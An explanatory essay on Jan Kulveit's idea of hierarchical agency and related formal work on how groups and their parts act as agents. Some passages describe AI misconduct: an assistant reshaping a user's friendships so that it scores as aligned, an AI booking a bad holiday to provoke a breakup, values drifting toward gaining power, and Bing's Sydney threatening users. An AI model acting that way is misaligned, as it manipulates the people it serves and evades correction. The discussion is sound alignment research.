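# Jan Kulveit's "Hierarchical Agency" and multipolar AI futures

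## What hierarchical agency means and what Kulveit's post claims

Hierarchical agency describes systems in which both the whole and its parts behave like agents. A company pursues a strategy while its employees pursue careers, and a state has aims that its citizens may not share. The term comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the goals that people intend for them. Jan Kulveit, a researcher in Prague, argues that alignment researchers have no good mathematical theory of how the whole and the parts of such systems relate, and that this gap holds up work on several problems.

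According to his profile on the discussion site LessWrong, Kulveit studied phase transitions, networks and complex systems as a physicist and later held a fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He now leads the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), a small team with an academic half at Charles University's Center for Theoretical Studies and a nonprofit half that gives it more flexibility and lets it pay competitive salaries. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* introduced the team in 2022 and listed hierarchical agency as one of its three research topics.

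Jan Kulveit published the fullest introduction to the idea, *Hierarchical Agency: A Missing Piece in AI Alignment*, on 27 November 2024. Several attempts at an ordinary introduction had stayed in draft, so he explained the idea to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and posted an edited transcript. He had asked Claude to play a curious interviewer who checks its understanding with paraphrases and examples, and he chose among several branches of the conversation. This format makes it harder to tell exactly what Kulveit believes, because many of the concrete examples are Claude's and Kulveit often answers with little more than a yes.

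The post ends "To be continued", but the lists of his later posts show no sequel. These lists cover LessWrong from June 2025 to May 2026 and the Effective Altruism Forum from December 2024 to October 2025. His one sequence on the latter forum, "Learning from crisis", is not about hierarchical agency. His profile still recommends the 2024 post. In October 2025, ACS Research's *ACS is hiring* advertised jobs in gradual disempowerment (the step-by-step loss of human influence to AI), the psychology of language models, and machine-learning work on agent foundations, but none of the openings mentioned hierarchical agency by name.

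### When a group counts as an agent

Kulveit takes his definition of an agent from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance uses what the system is for, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at seven because it was built to ring at the set time. The intentional stance involves attributing beliefs and desires to the system and working out what it would sensibly do next. Kulveit defines an agent as a system whose intentional description is short and efficient. In a May 2024 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan (Filan, in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*), he gives the example of a cat chasing a mouse. From that short description, a listener can predict a good deal about where the cat will go, while a physical description of the cat would be very long.

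This definition doesn't require a brain or consciousness, so it can apply to groups. Kulveit calls an agent made of other agents a "superagent" and each agent inside it a "subagent". "Super" here means that the agent contains others, not that it has superhuman ability.

In the post, Claude applied the definition to several cases. A corporation meets it easily, since people routinely predict what firms will do by asking what they want and what they believe about the market. An ant colony also meets it, since goals such as surviving, growing and protecting the queen may predict its behaviour better than studying each ant's encounters would. A crowd in a shopping centre does not, because the shoppers are agents but have no common plan. Individual habits and the physics of crowds predict where the crowd will move better than treating it as an agent does.

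Claude also asked about an ecosystem, but Kulveit didn't address the question. A lake fairly clearly fails the test, at least for ordinary purposes. The number of pike may recover after a hard winter, but an ecologist can predict this from birth and feeding rates, and saying that the lake wants its pike back doesn't help predict anything more.

Kulveit is interested in systems where at least two layers are worth treating as agents, so more than one layer has to pass this test. The ant colony may pass, but a single ant follows fairly simple rules and may be easier to predict from the design stance. A corporation is a clearer example because its employees clearly have beliefs and goals of their own.

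Usefulness also comes in degrees and depends on who is predicting what. A competitor who wants to know whether a firm will cut its prices can treat the firm as one agent, but a new chief executive who wants to know whether the sales department will sabotage a reorganisation should not. Kulveit doesn't say how much shorter the intentional description must be for a group to count as an agent, and he writes that he has no "satisfactory answer yet" on what separates a real superagent from a mere collection of agents. In a comment under the 2022 announcement, he had accepted that a definition of this kind makes the boundaries fluid. Fluid boundaries are tolerable in a working definition but awkward in a theory of conflict between levels, since two people could disagree about whether a conflict exists simply because they disagree about whether the upper level exists.

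### Relations across a level and between levels

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) describes relations between agents on the same level, such as two firms competing for a contract, as horizontal. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, deals mostly with horizontal relations. A vertical relation is one between a superagent and its own subagents, such as a firm and its staff. Vertical conflicts can be complicated, and ACS gives the example of a team in conflict with its company. Both the team and the company are superagents with respect to the individual employees, and they compete partly for those employees' loyalty.

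Kulveit's main example of a vertical relation gone wrong is a cult. He suggests to Filan that if we ignore the leader, the doctrine and the money, a cult is a superagent that gains agency while its members lose theirs. The members start to seem slightly robotic, carrying out a strategy that benefits the group.

The usual tools do not detect this harm. Economists and game theorists commonly represent what a person wants by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers. Suppose a recruit at first values an evening with friends at 10 and an evening spent recruiting strangers at 2, while the cult values them at 0 and 10. These numbers reflect an obvious conflict. After a year of pressure, the recruit's values have also become 0 and 10, so an evening of recruiting now gives both sides the most they can get. Judged by their current utility functions, the cult and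 its member are perfectly aligned, and the member, if asked, would approve of the arrangement.

Judging the outcome by the recruit's old values instead would imply that a gambler who stops wanting to gamble has also been harmed, since life without the casino rates badly by the gambler's old values. People change their values for both good and bad reasons, and a theory has to distinguish the two kinds of reason. It also can't treat the cult as an outside party acting on its members, because the cult consists of them.

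Dennett's test does not settle the matter either, because a fanatic is very easy to predict from beliefs and desires, perhaps easier than anyone else, and so still fully counts as an agent under it. The cult example requires a measure of how much agency a person has, or of whose goals the person's behaviour serves. Kulveit acknowledges in the interview that how to measure empowerment formally is an open question.

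A group can gain agency without taking it from its members. Kulveit says a well-functioning family has some agency of its own, and its members can do more because they belong to it. Filan adds that many people want to be part of something larger, which may be why religion is so popular, so a society can also suffer from too little agency at the higher level. If the parts take too much agency, the superagent may weaken or fall apart, as in cancer. Filan wonders whether a tumour is a new superagent, while Kulveit prefers to see it as one part breaking its contract with the rest of the body. The comparison between families and cults matters more for his purposes, because members of either may sincerely endorse the group, and a theory that could not distinguish the two would be of little use.

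### The argument for a theory

Kulveit starts from the claim that agents made of other agents are everywhere, including firms, states, social movements, bodies, and perhaps single minds. This is hard to deny under his definition, but it is also a weak claim, because a great many things count as agents if the only requirement is that describing them as agents is useful.

He then claims that existing mathematics only partly describes hierarchical agency. Game theory handles agents on one level. Social choice theory, which studies voting and other ways to combine preferences, goes from individuals up to a collective result but cannot easily express a corporation's wish for more loyal employees. In models of markets and traders, influence runs both ways, but the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) finds the permitted interactions too narrow. Kulveit wants a theory that uses the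 same kind of object at every level, can describe real situations, and represents goals and beliefs. He says that none exists, "at least as far as I know", which is an appropriate qualification for a claim about all of mathematics. ACS also grants that sociology, economics, political science and evolutionary biology contain partial or less formal answers.

Kulveit then applies the idea to AI. An AI trained to be both helpful and harmless may develop something like a separate part for each aim. A person who gives an AI instructions may want contradictory things. Companies and states already have more power than most individuals, and may come to run on AI. In each case, somebody has to say what a good relation between the whole and its parts would be. Kulveit concludes that one formalism would probably help with all of these problems, and he calls it "a critical missing piece" for AI safety.

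The post's conclusion is stronger than its argument supports, because problems with similar structures can need different solutions, and a theory can be helpful without being critical. One reader, drawing on physics, warned that the rules governing small parts often stop holding at larger scales, so a framework with the same interactions at every level may fail. Another pointed out that in economics, politics and psychology, mathematics usually describes pieces of a system, and people understand the whole by combining many tools.

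In his answer to the second reader, Kulveit gives his best reason for wanting mathematics in particular. To train a model to predict text, one can give it a formula that minimises the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, or one can tell it in English to adjust itself so that what it reads becomes less surprising. The English version depends on what the model takes "surprising" to mean, and that meaning may drift under heavy training. He thinks the same is true of words like "honesty", and that current methods can use such words because the training that relies on them is relatively shallow. If people want to specify how an AI's values may change, a formula should hold up better than a sentence as the AI becomes more capable. This is a good argument for exact specifications in general, but it does not show that one exists for relations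 between wholes and parts.

### The comparison with game theory

To make the hope plausible, Kulveit compares the present with the time before John von Neumann, Thomas Schelling and others developed game theory, the mathematics of conflict and cooperation. Knowledge of the subject was scattered across books on military strategy, gambling theory, board games and ethics. He suspects most people would have thought cooperation too fuzzy and human for equations. But a mathematically minded person might have noticed that people in these unrelated fields were confused in similar ways, and guessed that the problems shared a common structure. Kulveit believes hierarchical agency is in that position now. He tells Filan that in a world without game theory, a "game theory-shaped hole" would keep appearing in many places, with no single place to plug the theory in. He also mentions Claude Shannon, who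 developed an exact science of information when many people would have thought it too vague for mathematics.

These precedents show that a vague everyday notion can turn out to have a precise core. They are little evidence of how often that happens, because both are famous successes, and there are no comparable founding stories about notions that stayed vague. Similar confusion in many fields is also weak evidence that the fields share a hidden structure, since we would expect the same confusion if people were loosely applying "whole" and "part" to quite different things.

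Kulveit does not treat success as likely. He calls the project "a bit of a moonshot" and notes that inventing game theory took some of the best mathematicians of the last century. The comparison supports having a few people try, especially if the attempt takes few resources, but not delaying other alignment work until they have a result.

### Whether only the top agent matters

A reader of the post asked if the key question is simply whether the agent at the top of the hierarchy is aligned, since a powerful AI that directs many weaker ones would seem to be the one to worry about.

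Kulveit replied that "top" in his sense does not mean more powerful. A university's Tea Appreciation Society, for example, is a superagent, and its members are its subagents. The society has a little agency, since it can book a room and plan a tasting, but any of its members can do far more. In Kulveit's account, a whole firm is likewise the level above its boss, who is one of its parts, even though an organisation chart puts the boss at the top.

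A reader could still object that the key question is whether the most powerful agent is aligned, at whatever level it sits. A commenter on the 2022 announcement made roughly this argument, calling the problem between developers and a single AI "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal" than any other. If one system will soon be able to overrule everyone else, it is hard to see why clubs, firms and states should get equal attention.

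Kulveit's answer depends on his forecast that many kinds of AI, along with people and institutions, will hold some power at the same time. He tells Filan that much earlier safety work assumed the first really powerful AI would settle the complications of having many parties by sheer strength, and he doesn't think the world is on that path. He adds that even with one human and one AI, the human's own desires would conflict, and it is unclear what the AI should then do. So someone who rejects his forecast can set aside much of what he says about institutions, but still has to decide which of a person's conflicting wishes the AI should serve.

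## What a theory of nested agents must do, and the attempts so far

Jan Kulveit sets three demanding requirements for a theory of nested agents. It must be scale-free, meaning that it uses the same type of object at every level, so a firm, an employee and an industry association that the firm joins are all agents in the mathematics. It must be able to express real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases like the cult. And it must allow the objects' beliefs and goals to differ from one level to the next.

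Kulveit's favourite test for a candidate theory is whether it can express the statement that a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal. This is hard because the theory has to represent the corporation as having wants, the employees as having goals of their own, and a change in those goals as what the corporation wants.

### What existing frameworks can express

Social choice theory fails the test because it covers only how members' preferences determine the group's result, not how the group influences its members. Kulveit also told Filan that the result is typically something like a contract, which isn't an agent. This is slightly unfair to the field, since in Kenneth Arrow's classic version the result is a ranking of the options, the same type of object as each voter's ranking. But the voters' rankings are fixed inputs, so the theory still can't represent a group that wants them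 to change.

Markets do better, since traders set the price and the price determines which traders get richer. Filan raised two designs from AI research that treat a single mind as a market. In one, simple traders bet against each other on whether mathematical statements are true. In the other, tiny agents bid for control of the next action and collect the reward it brings. A corporation of this kind could at least pay loyal traders more. Kulveit objects that the participants can exchange only orders and bids, whereas employees also talk, advise each other and make side deals, and that even a few side deals change how a market behaves. He also worries that markets drive out the weaker parts. Filan noted that the auction design partly avoids this by giving every bidder some money, so that even an unlucky one can eventually bid again.

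Cartesian frames, a framework by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, represent an agent as a table. Each row is something the agent could do, each column is something the environment could do, and each cell holds the resulting world. One can divide agents into smaller agents, but the table doesn't record which worlds an agent prefers. Kulveit hoped someone would add goals, and as of May 2024 he knew of nobody who had.

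Kulveit is most hopeful about active inference, a theory from neuroscience. It holds that a brain constantly predicts its own inputs and reduces any mismatch by revising the prediction or by acting to make it come true. A goal is a prediction that the agent will not revise. For example, someone who stubbornly expects to be warm puts on a coat. Kulveit likes that the theory treats beliefs and goals as the same type of thing, and that in the versions closest to neuroscience, signals pass both up and down between levels. A corporation's wish for loyal employees might then be a stubborn prediction that they are loyal, though Kulveit does not claim that anyone has worked this out.

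Since then, researchers have made progress on the upward direction. In *As One and Many* (2025), Waade, Olesen and colleagues simulated a group of active inference agents facing a three-armed slot machine. They fixed the group's boundary in advance, then fitted an active inference model to the group's choices as if the group were a single agent. The same kind of model worked for the members and for the group, but the group's settings did not follow from the members' in any simple way. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes a school of fish that, as a whole, forms something like a belief about where the water gets darker, although the individual fish follow simple rules.

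Neither model includes a group with goals about its own members, and the usual construction makes such goals hard to add. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) explains how to describe several coupled agents as one. The members' outward-facing senses and actions become those of the group, while whatever they use to observe and influence each other becomes part of the group's internal state. If the group is a corporation, its employees become part of its internal state, and its model of the world covers only what lies outside it.

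In the 2024 interview, Kulveit said his group was using ideas from active inference to model agents with limited rationality. *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland et al., 2024), a workshop paper, fits that description. It defines agents that reduce the gap between what they expect to happen and what they prefer, and analyses where several such agents settle when they interact. This is mostly a theory of horizontal relations, though the paper also compares these agents with ones that minimise the gap jointly, which bears on the group as a whole. ACS does not appear to have published a formalism for hierarchical agency by late 2026. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that the broader agenda, which includes Kulveit, has the equivalent of only five to ten full-time researchers.

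### Alice, Bob and the cake

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research, proposed a rival approach called coalitional agency in March 2025. He thinks active inference handles beliefs and goals well but lacks a way for the goals inside one agent to compete and bargain. Game theory covers bargaining, but he considers its standard account of how agents merge too rigid.

Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and want to merge into one agent that maximises expected utility. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies, under fairly mild assumptions, that the merged agent's utility must be a weighted average of theirs. If there are ten cakes and Alice gets *a* of them, the merged agent maximises *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × (10 − *a*), where *w* is Alice's weight. No weight makes the agent prefer an even split to every other division. It gives all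 ten cakes to Alice if *w* is above one half, and all ten to Bob if *w* is below one half. At exactly one half, every division scores 5, so the agent is indifferent, and a tiny incentive would be enough to make it give everything to one of them.

They could toss a coin for the cakes. But an expected utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, and whoever loses has a reason to back out.

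Ngo proposes instead that Alice and Bob bargain over how to make decisions. To divide a cake, for example, one can cut and the other choose, which protects each of them whatever the other does. Unlike a deal about outcomes, a procedure also covers decisions that neither of them foresaw. For a whole mind or organisation, Ngo suggests a prediction market whose prices would be the coalition's beliefs, auctions to choose its actions, and votes on values to set its goals. He conjectures that utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often end up with something like this, but he has not proved it.

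The cake example depends on the assumption that a tenth cake is worth as much as the first. If Alice and Bob value cake by its square root, an equally weighted sum gives about 4.5 for five cakes each and 3.2 for ten to one person, so the merged agent shares. One commenter added that even the original Alice and Bob could agree to give every cake to whoever turns out cheaper to supply, since both would get more cake on average. Ngo answered that this deal rewards both of them for lying about their costs and the loser for leaving. His reply is a better argument than the cake example, because a weighted average works if everybody's preferences are known and everybody keeps their promises, and neither is true in firms and states.

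Another critic doubted that the members of a coalition remain distinct agents. A Portuguese man o' war is a colony of specialised organisms, but they depend on one another so completely that most people take it for a single jellyfish. If close cooperation usually leads to this kind of dependence, a single utility function may describe a mature superagent well enough, and bargaining among its members matters only while it forms.

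Ngo also objects to the word "hierarchical", because a theory with three layers that do three different things is hierarchical but not scale-free. He thinks "coalitional" is closer to what he and Kulveit want, since coalitions divide into smaller coalitions, as a political party divides into factions.

### Agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) give the most developed mathematics so far in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes the agent favours and tends to bring about. In their main results, the agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives that outcome. They chose the logarithm because developers train language models to maximise the log-probability of text.

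A group of agents is another distribution over the same outcomes. In the logarithmic pool, an outcome's probability is the product of the agents' probabilities for it, each raised to the power of that agent's weight, rescaled so that the total over all outcomes is one. This amounts to adding the agents' weighted log utilities. The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities. Each agent's welfare gap is its expected log score under the group's distribution minus its expected log score under its own. A positive gap means the agent does better in the group than alone.

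Suppose two friends choose dinner together, and their preferences have equal weight. Both nearly always want soup, but the first sometimes wants fish and the second sometimes wants curry.

| | Soup | Fish | Curry | Each friend's expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First friend alone | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.358 |
| Second friend alone | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.358 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 | −0.318 |
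| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.445 |

Under the logarithmic pool both friends gain about 0.04, because multiplying the probabilities penalises any dish that either dislikes, which makes soup, which they share, more likely. Under the linear pool both lose, because each has to eat the other's dish more often and soup is no more likely than before.

Lee and colleagues prove that the linear pool can never make some agents better off without making others worse off. This is because an agent's welfare gap equals its own uncertainty, minus the group's uncertainty, minus a penalty for how far the group's distribution is from the agent's. The group's distribution is a weighted average of the agents' distributions, so it is at least as uncertain as they are on average, and the weighted sum of the gaps is negative unless all the agents are identical.

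The logarithmic pool also fails when there are only two outcomes. Suppose the only options are soup and fish, and the friends give soup 60% and 90%. The pool gives it about 79%. Both friends prefer soup, so the first gains from the higher probability and the second loses from the lower one. If they preferred different dishes, both would lose. With three or more outcomes, groups in which everyone gains exist for any number of agents, although some sets of agents cannot form one under any weights. When such a group exists, it can still be divided so that every part gains after small changes to its distribution.

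The friends gain from joining only because a lone agent in this model picks at random in proportion to its preferences, and so sometimes eats a dish it hardly likes. If either friend could have soup every night, the score would be −0.105, far better than the pool's −0.318. Picking at random is a sensible description of how a language model samples its next word, but a strange description of how an employee decides whether to join a firm.

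The most relevant result for hierarchical agency is Theorem 14, which makes one kind of vertical conflict precise by showing that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. In the dinner example, we can split the first friend into two equally weighted drives, one that wants curry about 0.1% of the time and another that wants it about 9% of the time, with soup and fish in the same ratio as before. Pooled, they give exactly the friend's original distribution, so the group's dinners do not change and the friend still gains 0.04. The drive that wants more curry also gains, but the curry-hating drive falls from −0.312 to −0.381 because the group serves curry 3% of the time. In the same way, a department can do well out of a merger that is bad for one of its teams.

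Lee and colleagues also apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model towards a helpful persona ("Luigi") seems to make its opposite easier to elicit. They prove that if developers raise the helpful persona's weight while the model's overall behaviour barely changes, and no other persona on the helpful side loses weight, then some opposing persona must gain weight. This follows largely from the conditions, since something must offset the helpful persona's added weight if overall behaviour barely changes.

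The theory clearly meets Kulveit's first requirement. Parts, wholes and larger wholes are all distributions over the same outcomes, and replacing an agent with subagents whose pooled distribution matches its own leaves the larger group unchanged. The theory does less well on expressiveness. It covers conflicts of interest between levels, but only at a single moment, and it takes the weights as given and doesn't model bargaining. It also doesn't solve the cake problem. If Alice's and Bob's log utilities for cake are linear in their share, an equally weighted pool gives the same probability to "all to Alice", "all to Bob" and "half each".

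Subagents are also too easy to find. Any distribution can be split into any number of different distributions that pool back to it, so the mathematics doesn't determine which parts of a real system are agents. Lee and colleagues accept that the parts need not match anything identifiable inside a trained model. Ngo has suggested a stricter test, according to the *Notes on Compositional Agency*, but the theorems don't include it. Under this test, a part counts as a subagent only if it is aware of its situation and responds strategically to it.

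The theory represents goals and beliefs only in a limited way, since one distribution stands for both. It also handles the loyalty sentence badly. If "the staff are loyal" is included among the outcomes, a corporation can give it a high probability, but the corporation's distribution is only a combination of its members' distributions. If every member rates loyalty below disloyalty, the corporation must too, whereas a real firm can press for a loyalty that nobody in it particularly wants. Even if the corporation does favour loyalty, nothing in the theory lets it act on the employees' distributions, so influence still runs only from members to the corporation, as in social choice theory.

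### When a group has intentions of its own

All of this assumes we already know which groups are agents. A reviewer of Kulveit's post suggested a toy model for identifying them. In this model, a decision shows intent if it is the single best choice under some set of beliefs and some utility function. The same definition applies to a set of agents if we treat their decisions as one joint decision.

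Suppose two people each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, and both flip. Each can have individual intent, for example if each wants to match the other but believes the other would predict and counter any definite choice, so that flipping is the best option. But the pair has no collective intent. The four possible results are equally likely, and an even mix of them isn't strictly better than the best one under any utility function. If both choose heads, the pair has collective intent, since it could want two heads.

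The definition is precise but too broad. It would count two strangers who both happen to choose heads as a collective agent, because the model covers only a single decision and leaves out what they would do if circumstances changed.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) do ask this in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. Like Kulveit, they count a group as an agent if treating it as one helps predict its behaviour. They point out that anything can count as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, so they reserve non-trivial agency for things whose behaviour changes when their surroundings change. To connect the levels, they use causal abstraction, a method for checking whether a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a more detailed one.

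Their main example is an actor-critic system, a common design for training AI by trial and reward. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward accurately. Neither is trying to maximise the real reward, yet the system as a whole seems to be. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that this is because a model with one reward-seeking agent is a valid abstraction of the model with two agents. They also measure how far different voting rules turn a set of voters into one agent, which fits Kulveit's view that agency comes in degrees.

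This is probably the best answer so far to Kulveit's open question of what separates a superagent from a mere collection of agents. The loyalty sentence remains a problem because the simpler model replaces the actor and the critic with a single agent, which then has no one left to have wishes about. Kulveit wants a theory that describes both levels at once.

### Whether one theory should cover every scale

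A theory can use one type of object at every scale and still let its behaviour depend on size. Game theorists, for example, call both a person and a state a player without assuming that states behave like people. So the reader who warned from physics that rules change between scales has a fair point, but it doesn't quite count against the first requirement. In fact, the theory would have to let behaviour depend on size. The *Notes on Compositional Agency* include a conjecture that groups of more than about a thousand people communicate too poorly to share complex values, so they fall back on the simplest aim, to keep existing. The evidence is a handful of examples, such as communist states that turned nationalist, but if the conjecture is even roughly right, the most important facts about large superagents will be about their size.

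One commenter pointed to a related gap, arguing that selection determines which groups become agents and how far ahead they plan. Ants in a colony mostly cooperate because selection acts on the colony as a whole, and a company can plan ten years ahead only if competitors can't bankrupt it sooner. On this argument, a theory of wholes and parts could describe a colony well without explaining why ants form one and pike don't. The commenter added that selection doesn't explain everything either, since millions of people manage to run a country together. A scale-free theory would need to take such facts as inputs, which makes it less complete but still of some use.

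Organisational economics is a more awkward rival, since it has studied bosses and workers for decades and already applies to AI. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), AI "CEOs" hire other agents to build software. Early in training, every specialist reports to the CEO. Later, the CEO tends to hire a lead developer, who builds a first version for the others to extend. This fits older economic models in which hierarchies reduce the effort spent on communication. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) models agents that can share costs by joining a group with a self-interested leader. The leader can become harder to hold to account as the group grows.

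Kulveit could reply that these are relations between subagents, since a boss is only one of the firm's parts. But an economist can also treat the firm as a single player whose payoff rises with its employees' loyalty, and let it spend money on raising that loyalty. This model expresses the test sentence quite well, but it doesn't explain how the firm's payoff arises from the people in it. The frameworks that do explain this cannot express the firm's wish for loyalty, and nobody has yet combined the two approaches.

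A single theory may not be necessary. *A phylogeny of agents* gives some support to the reader who expected complex systems to require many partial tools. It considers a fully automated firm made of many AIs, which one can describe as a market, a system that predicts its inputs, or a single utility maximiser. The firm may look aligned under one description and misaligned under another. A manager could reasonably use all three, but if they lead to different conclusions about whether the firm is safe, somebody has to decide which one to trust, and a collection of partial tools does not include a rule for that.

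## Conflict inside one mind, human or artificial

Kulveit thinks the parts of a single mind raise the same problem as the members of a firm, although the parts are harder to find and a firm's members can at least be asked what they want. The problem arises even in the simplest case, where one AI serves one person, as Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) describe in *The self-unalignment problem*. Researchers usually treat alignment as a relation between an AI and a person, in which the AI does what the person wants. Kulveit and Hadshar ask whether people are aligned with themselves, and they think the answer is either no or unclear for most definitions of alignment.

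### One person, three AIs

In a toy model from the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, a person H consists of several parts with different wants, a model of the world that the parts share, and a rule that turns the wants into actions. The parts may or may not be worth treating as agents. An alignment procedure, f, takes H and yields an AI, f(H). The difficulty is that "what H wants" could mean the rule's output, the wants of the parts, or whatever a better rule would produce.

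Suppose Eva wants to spend her evenings resting, studying for a language exam and seeing friends. Her rule is to do whichever she wants most. From Monday to Thursday, her desire to rest scores 6, to study 5 and to see friends 3, so she watches television. On Friday a friend writes, her desire to see friends rises to 8, and she decides to go out. But whenever she looks back on the week on Sunday, she concludes that she should have studied.

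An AI that serves Eva's present choice books a table on Friday. An AI that serves her most frequent want turns on the television, and one that serves her reflective judgement opens the textbook and perhaps declines the invitation for her. All three rely on true facts about her, so more data would not make them agree.

An AI can do harm by taking a request at face value or by looking past it. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine a user who asks an assistant for help being more productive at work. The assistant takes the request at face value and makes the user care less about friends, family, sport and art. In another of their cases, a user asks for a nice holiday destination for a couple. The AI simulates years of the user's inner dialogue, concludes that the user really wants to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel.

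ACS also warns that an AI may start pressuring people to be more consistent. An AI that always suggests television matches Eva's choice on four evenings out of five. If it could weaken her friendships over some months, until a message from a friend raised her wish to see friends only to 5, it would match her choice every evening. Nobody would have asked it to do this, but simplifying Eva is an effective way to score well. The AI would look perfectly aligned with her throughout, much as the cult does with its converted recruit.

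The danger requires an AI that can influence Eva for a long time and is rewarded for the later results. An assistant scored separately on each reply has much less incentive to influence her. ACS says only that the pressure seems likely under some definitions of alignment. In a comment on the 2023 post, Micah Carroll said that current alignment techniques fail to deal with the problem. He pointed to his own work on reward functions that an AI can influence, which formalises part of the problem.

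Letting the parts bargain may not avoid these problems. A theorem by Andrew Critch shows that when the parts disagree about the world, an efficient bargain shifts weight toward those that predict events better. Suppose two parts start with equal weight, and one gives an 80% chance to an event that the other gives 20%. If the event happens, their weights become 4 to 1, and after a second such event 16 to 1, because each part agreed in advance to accept less weight in the situations it thought unlikely. Kulveit and Hadshar find this "somewhat cruel". A part that needs a lot of thought to work out its values has less left for prediction, and would lose influence for that reason alone.

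They have more sympathy for coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. They think it addresses the right problem, but that nobody has turned it into something a developer could train a model on. One reader suggested a simpler approach, in which the AI does what people say and avoids damage. Kulveit answered that this only returns to the output of the person's own rule, and that a strict ban on damage could prevent the AI from doing anything, since nearly every action carries some risk.

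Another reader didn't mind if a person's wants could be reconciled in many ways, as long as the process that led to one of them was trustworthy by our own standards. Kulveit replied that the number of outcomes wasn't his main worry. He would expect reasonable results from people who deliberated for thousands of years, but not from a series of language models that each decided how to train the next. So the two mostly agree about the goal, but they lack a way to recognise a trustworthy process.

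### An AI with conflicting aims

An AI trained to be helpful and harmless faces a similar conflict when someone asks which painkillers are dangerous to combine. A full answer would be more helpful, but the person asking may be at risk, which is a reason for caution. Training produces some balance between the two aims, but nobody writes down the rule. Kulveit told Filan that nothing too strange may happen while the system is not very smart, but he worries more about what happens as it becomes more capable. People who grow older sometimes suppress wishes that now seem foolish to them, and the AI might do the same with some of the aims its developers gave it.

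Kulveit's favourite example is Sydney, the code name of the chatbot Microsoft released with its Bing search engine in 2023. In a long conversation with a New York Times reporter, Sydney fantasised about hacking, declared its love and urged him to leave his wife. Most people took this as plain misalignment. Kulveit and Hadshar point out that it also gave the reporter the shocking story he probably wanted. They then imagine that Microsoft had given Sydney three instructions: avoid illegal or offensive content, help the user, and be engaging. A declaration of love is engaging and arguably not offensive. Microsoft's interests may have conflicted too, with one part of the company craving attention and another fearing bad publicity.

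They argue that if nobody specifies how an AI should handle conflicting wants, almost any behaviour counts as aligned with something. They do not conclude that Sydney was smart or well aligned. Their argument is right, but it also limits what the example can show. If Sydney had politely changed the subject, it would have been aligned with the publicity department. The reading fits whatever the chatbot did, so it is no evidence that conflicting instructions caused its behaviour. The reading also fits Sydney's conversation with the reporter better than its conversations with other users. Sydney threatened some of them, and it is hard to find a want of theirs that this served.

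Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes a more specific way that conflicting aims can develop. An agent systematises its values when it starts treating them as special cases of a simpler, broader value. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarians, who begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare. A preference for simplicity encourages this change, while the wish to keep one's existing values, which Ngo calls conservatism, discourages it. The balance varies by subject. For example, people rarely feel the need to systematise their taste in food.

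Ngo worries that an AI might start with mostly acceptable values and systematise them badly. Curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of stockpiling resources could all become the goal of "gaining power over the world". Obedience and ordinary morality might instead become the goal of doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions, which would be far better. Values can also narrow. An AI that values resources in general, but trains only where money is the sole resource, may end up valuing just money. In 2023 Ngo knew of no AI that had systematised even its beliefs in this high-level way. He expected early human-level AIs to be more conservative about systematising than people are, because human brains have less space and less data to work with.

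Kulveit thinks systematisation happens among conflicting parts of a mind, and he doubts that many self-described utilitarians have really simplified their values. He suspects that a verbal part of the mind has adopted the theory and is fighting the other parts, sometimes by suppressing them. Ngo replied that he does not know what being "self-aligned" would concretely mean, and that it is undesirable either to systematise one's values completely or to keep them all as they are. If Kulveit is right, an AI's suppressed aims remain in it and may resurface in an unusual situation. On Ngo's account, the old aims may survive only as means to the new one, and the AI would drop them once they stopped being useful.

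### Kindness to the parts

Kulveit contrasts an inner dictatorship, in which one part of a mind takes control and suppresses the opposition, with a mind whose parts all benefit from belonging to it. He told Filan that he wants to reduce the risks from advanced AI, but also to drink good tea and spend time with his partner, and he hopes that each of these wants benefits from being part of him. In the 2024 post, he describes the "Holy grail" as a formalism that could state exactly what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents, or for values to change fairly. Developers could then ask an AI to treat a user's conflicting wants in this way, including wants that usually lose.

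A first definition of kindness might require that no part does worse inside the whole than it would alone. The welfare gap of Lee and colleagues measures roughly this. Under her present rule, Eva never acts on her wish to study, so a kinder rule would give studying an evening or two. But Eva could also meet the requirement by ceasing to care about the exam, since no part of her would then be missing out. As with the cult and the gambler, the definition therefore has to limit how the whole may change its parts, while still letting people outgrow some of their wishes.

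Kulveit wants the definition to be mathematical because he expects a formula to stay reliable under more optimisation than an instruction in words. His example, the KL divergence, does have this property. It is zero when the model's probabilities match those of the data and positive otherwise, so however strongly the model is optimised, it can get the best score only by matching the data. If a judge instead rates how unsurprised the model seems, the model can score well by learning what the judge rates highly, even if it predicts the data poorly.

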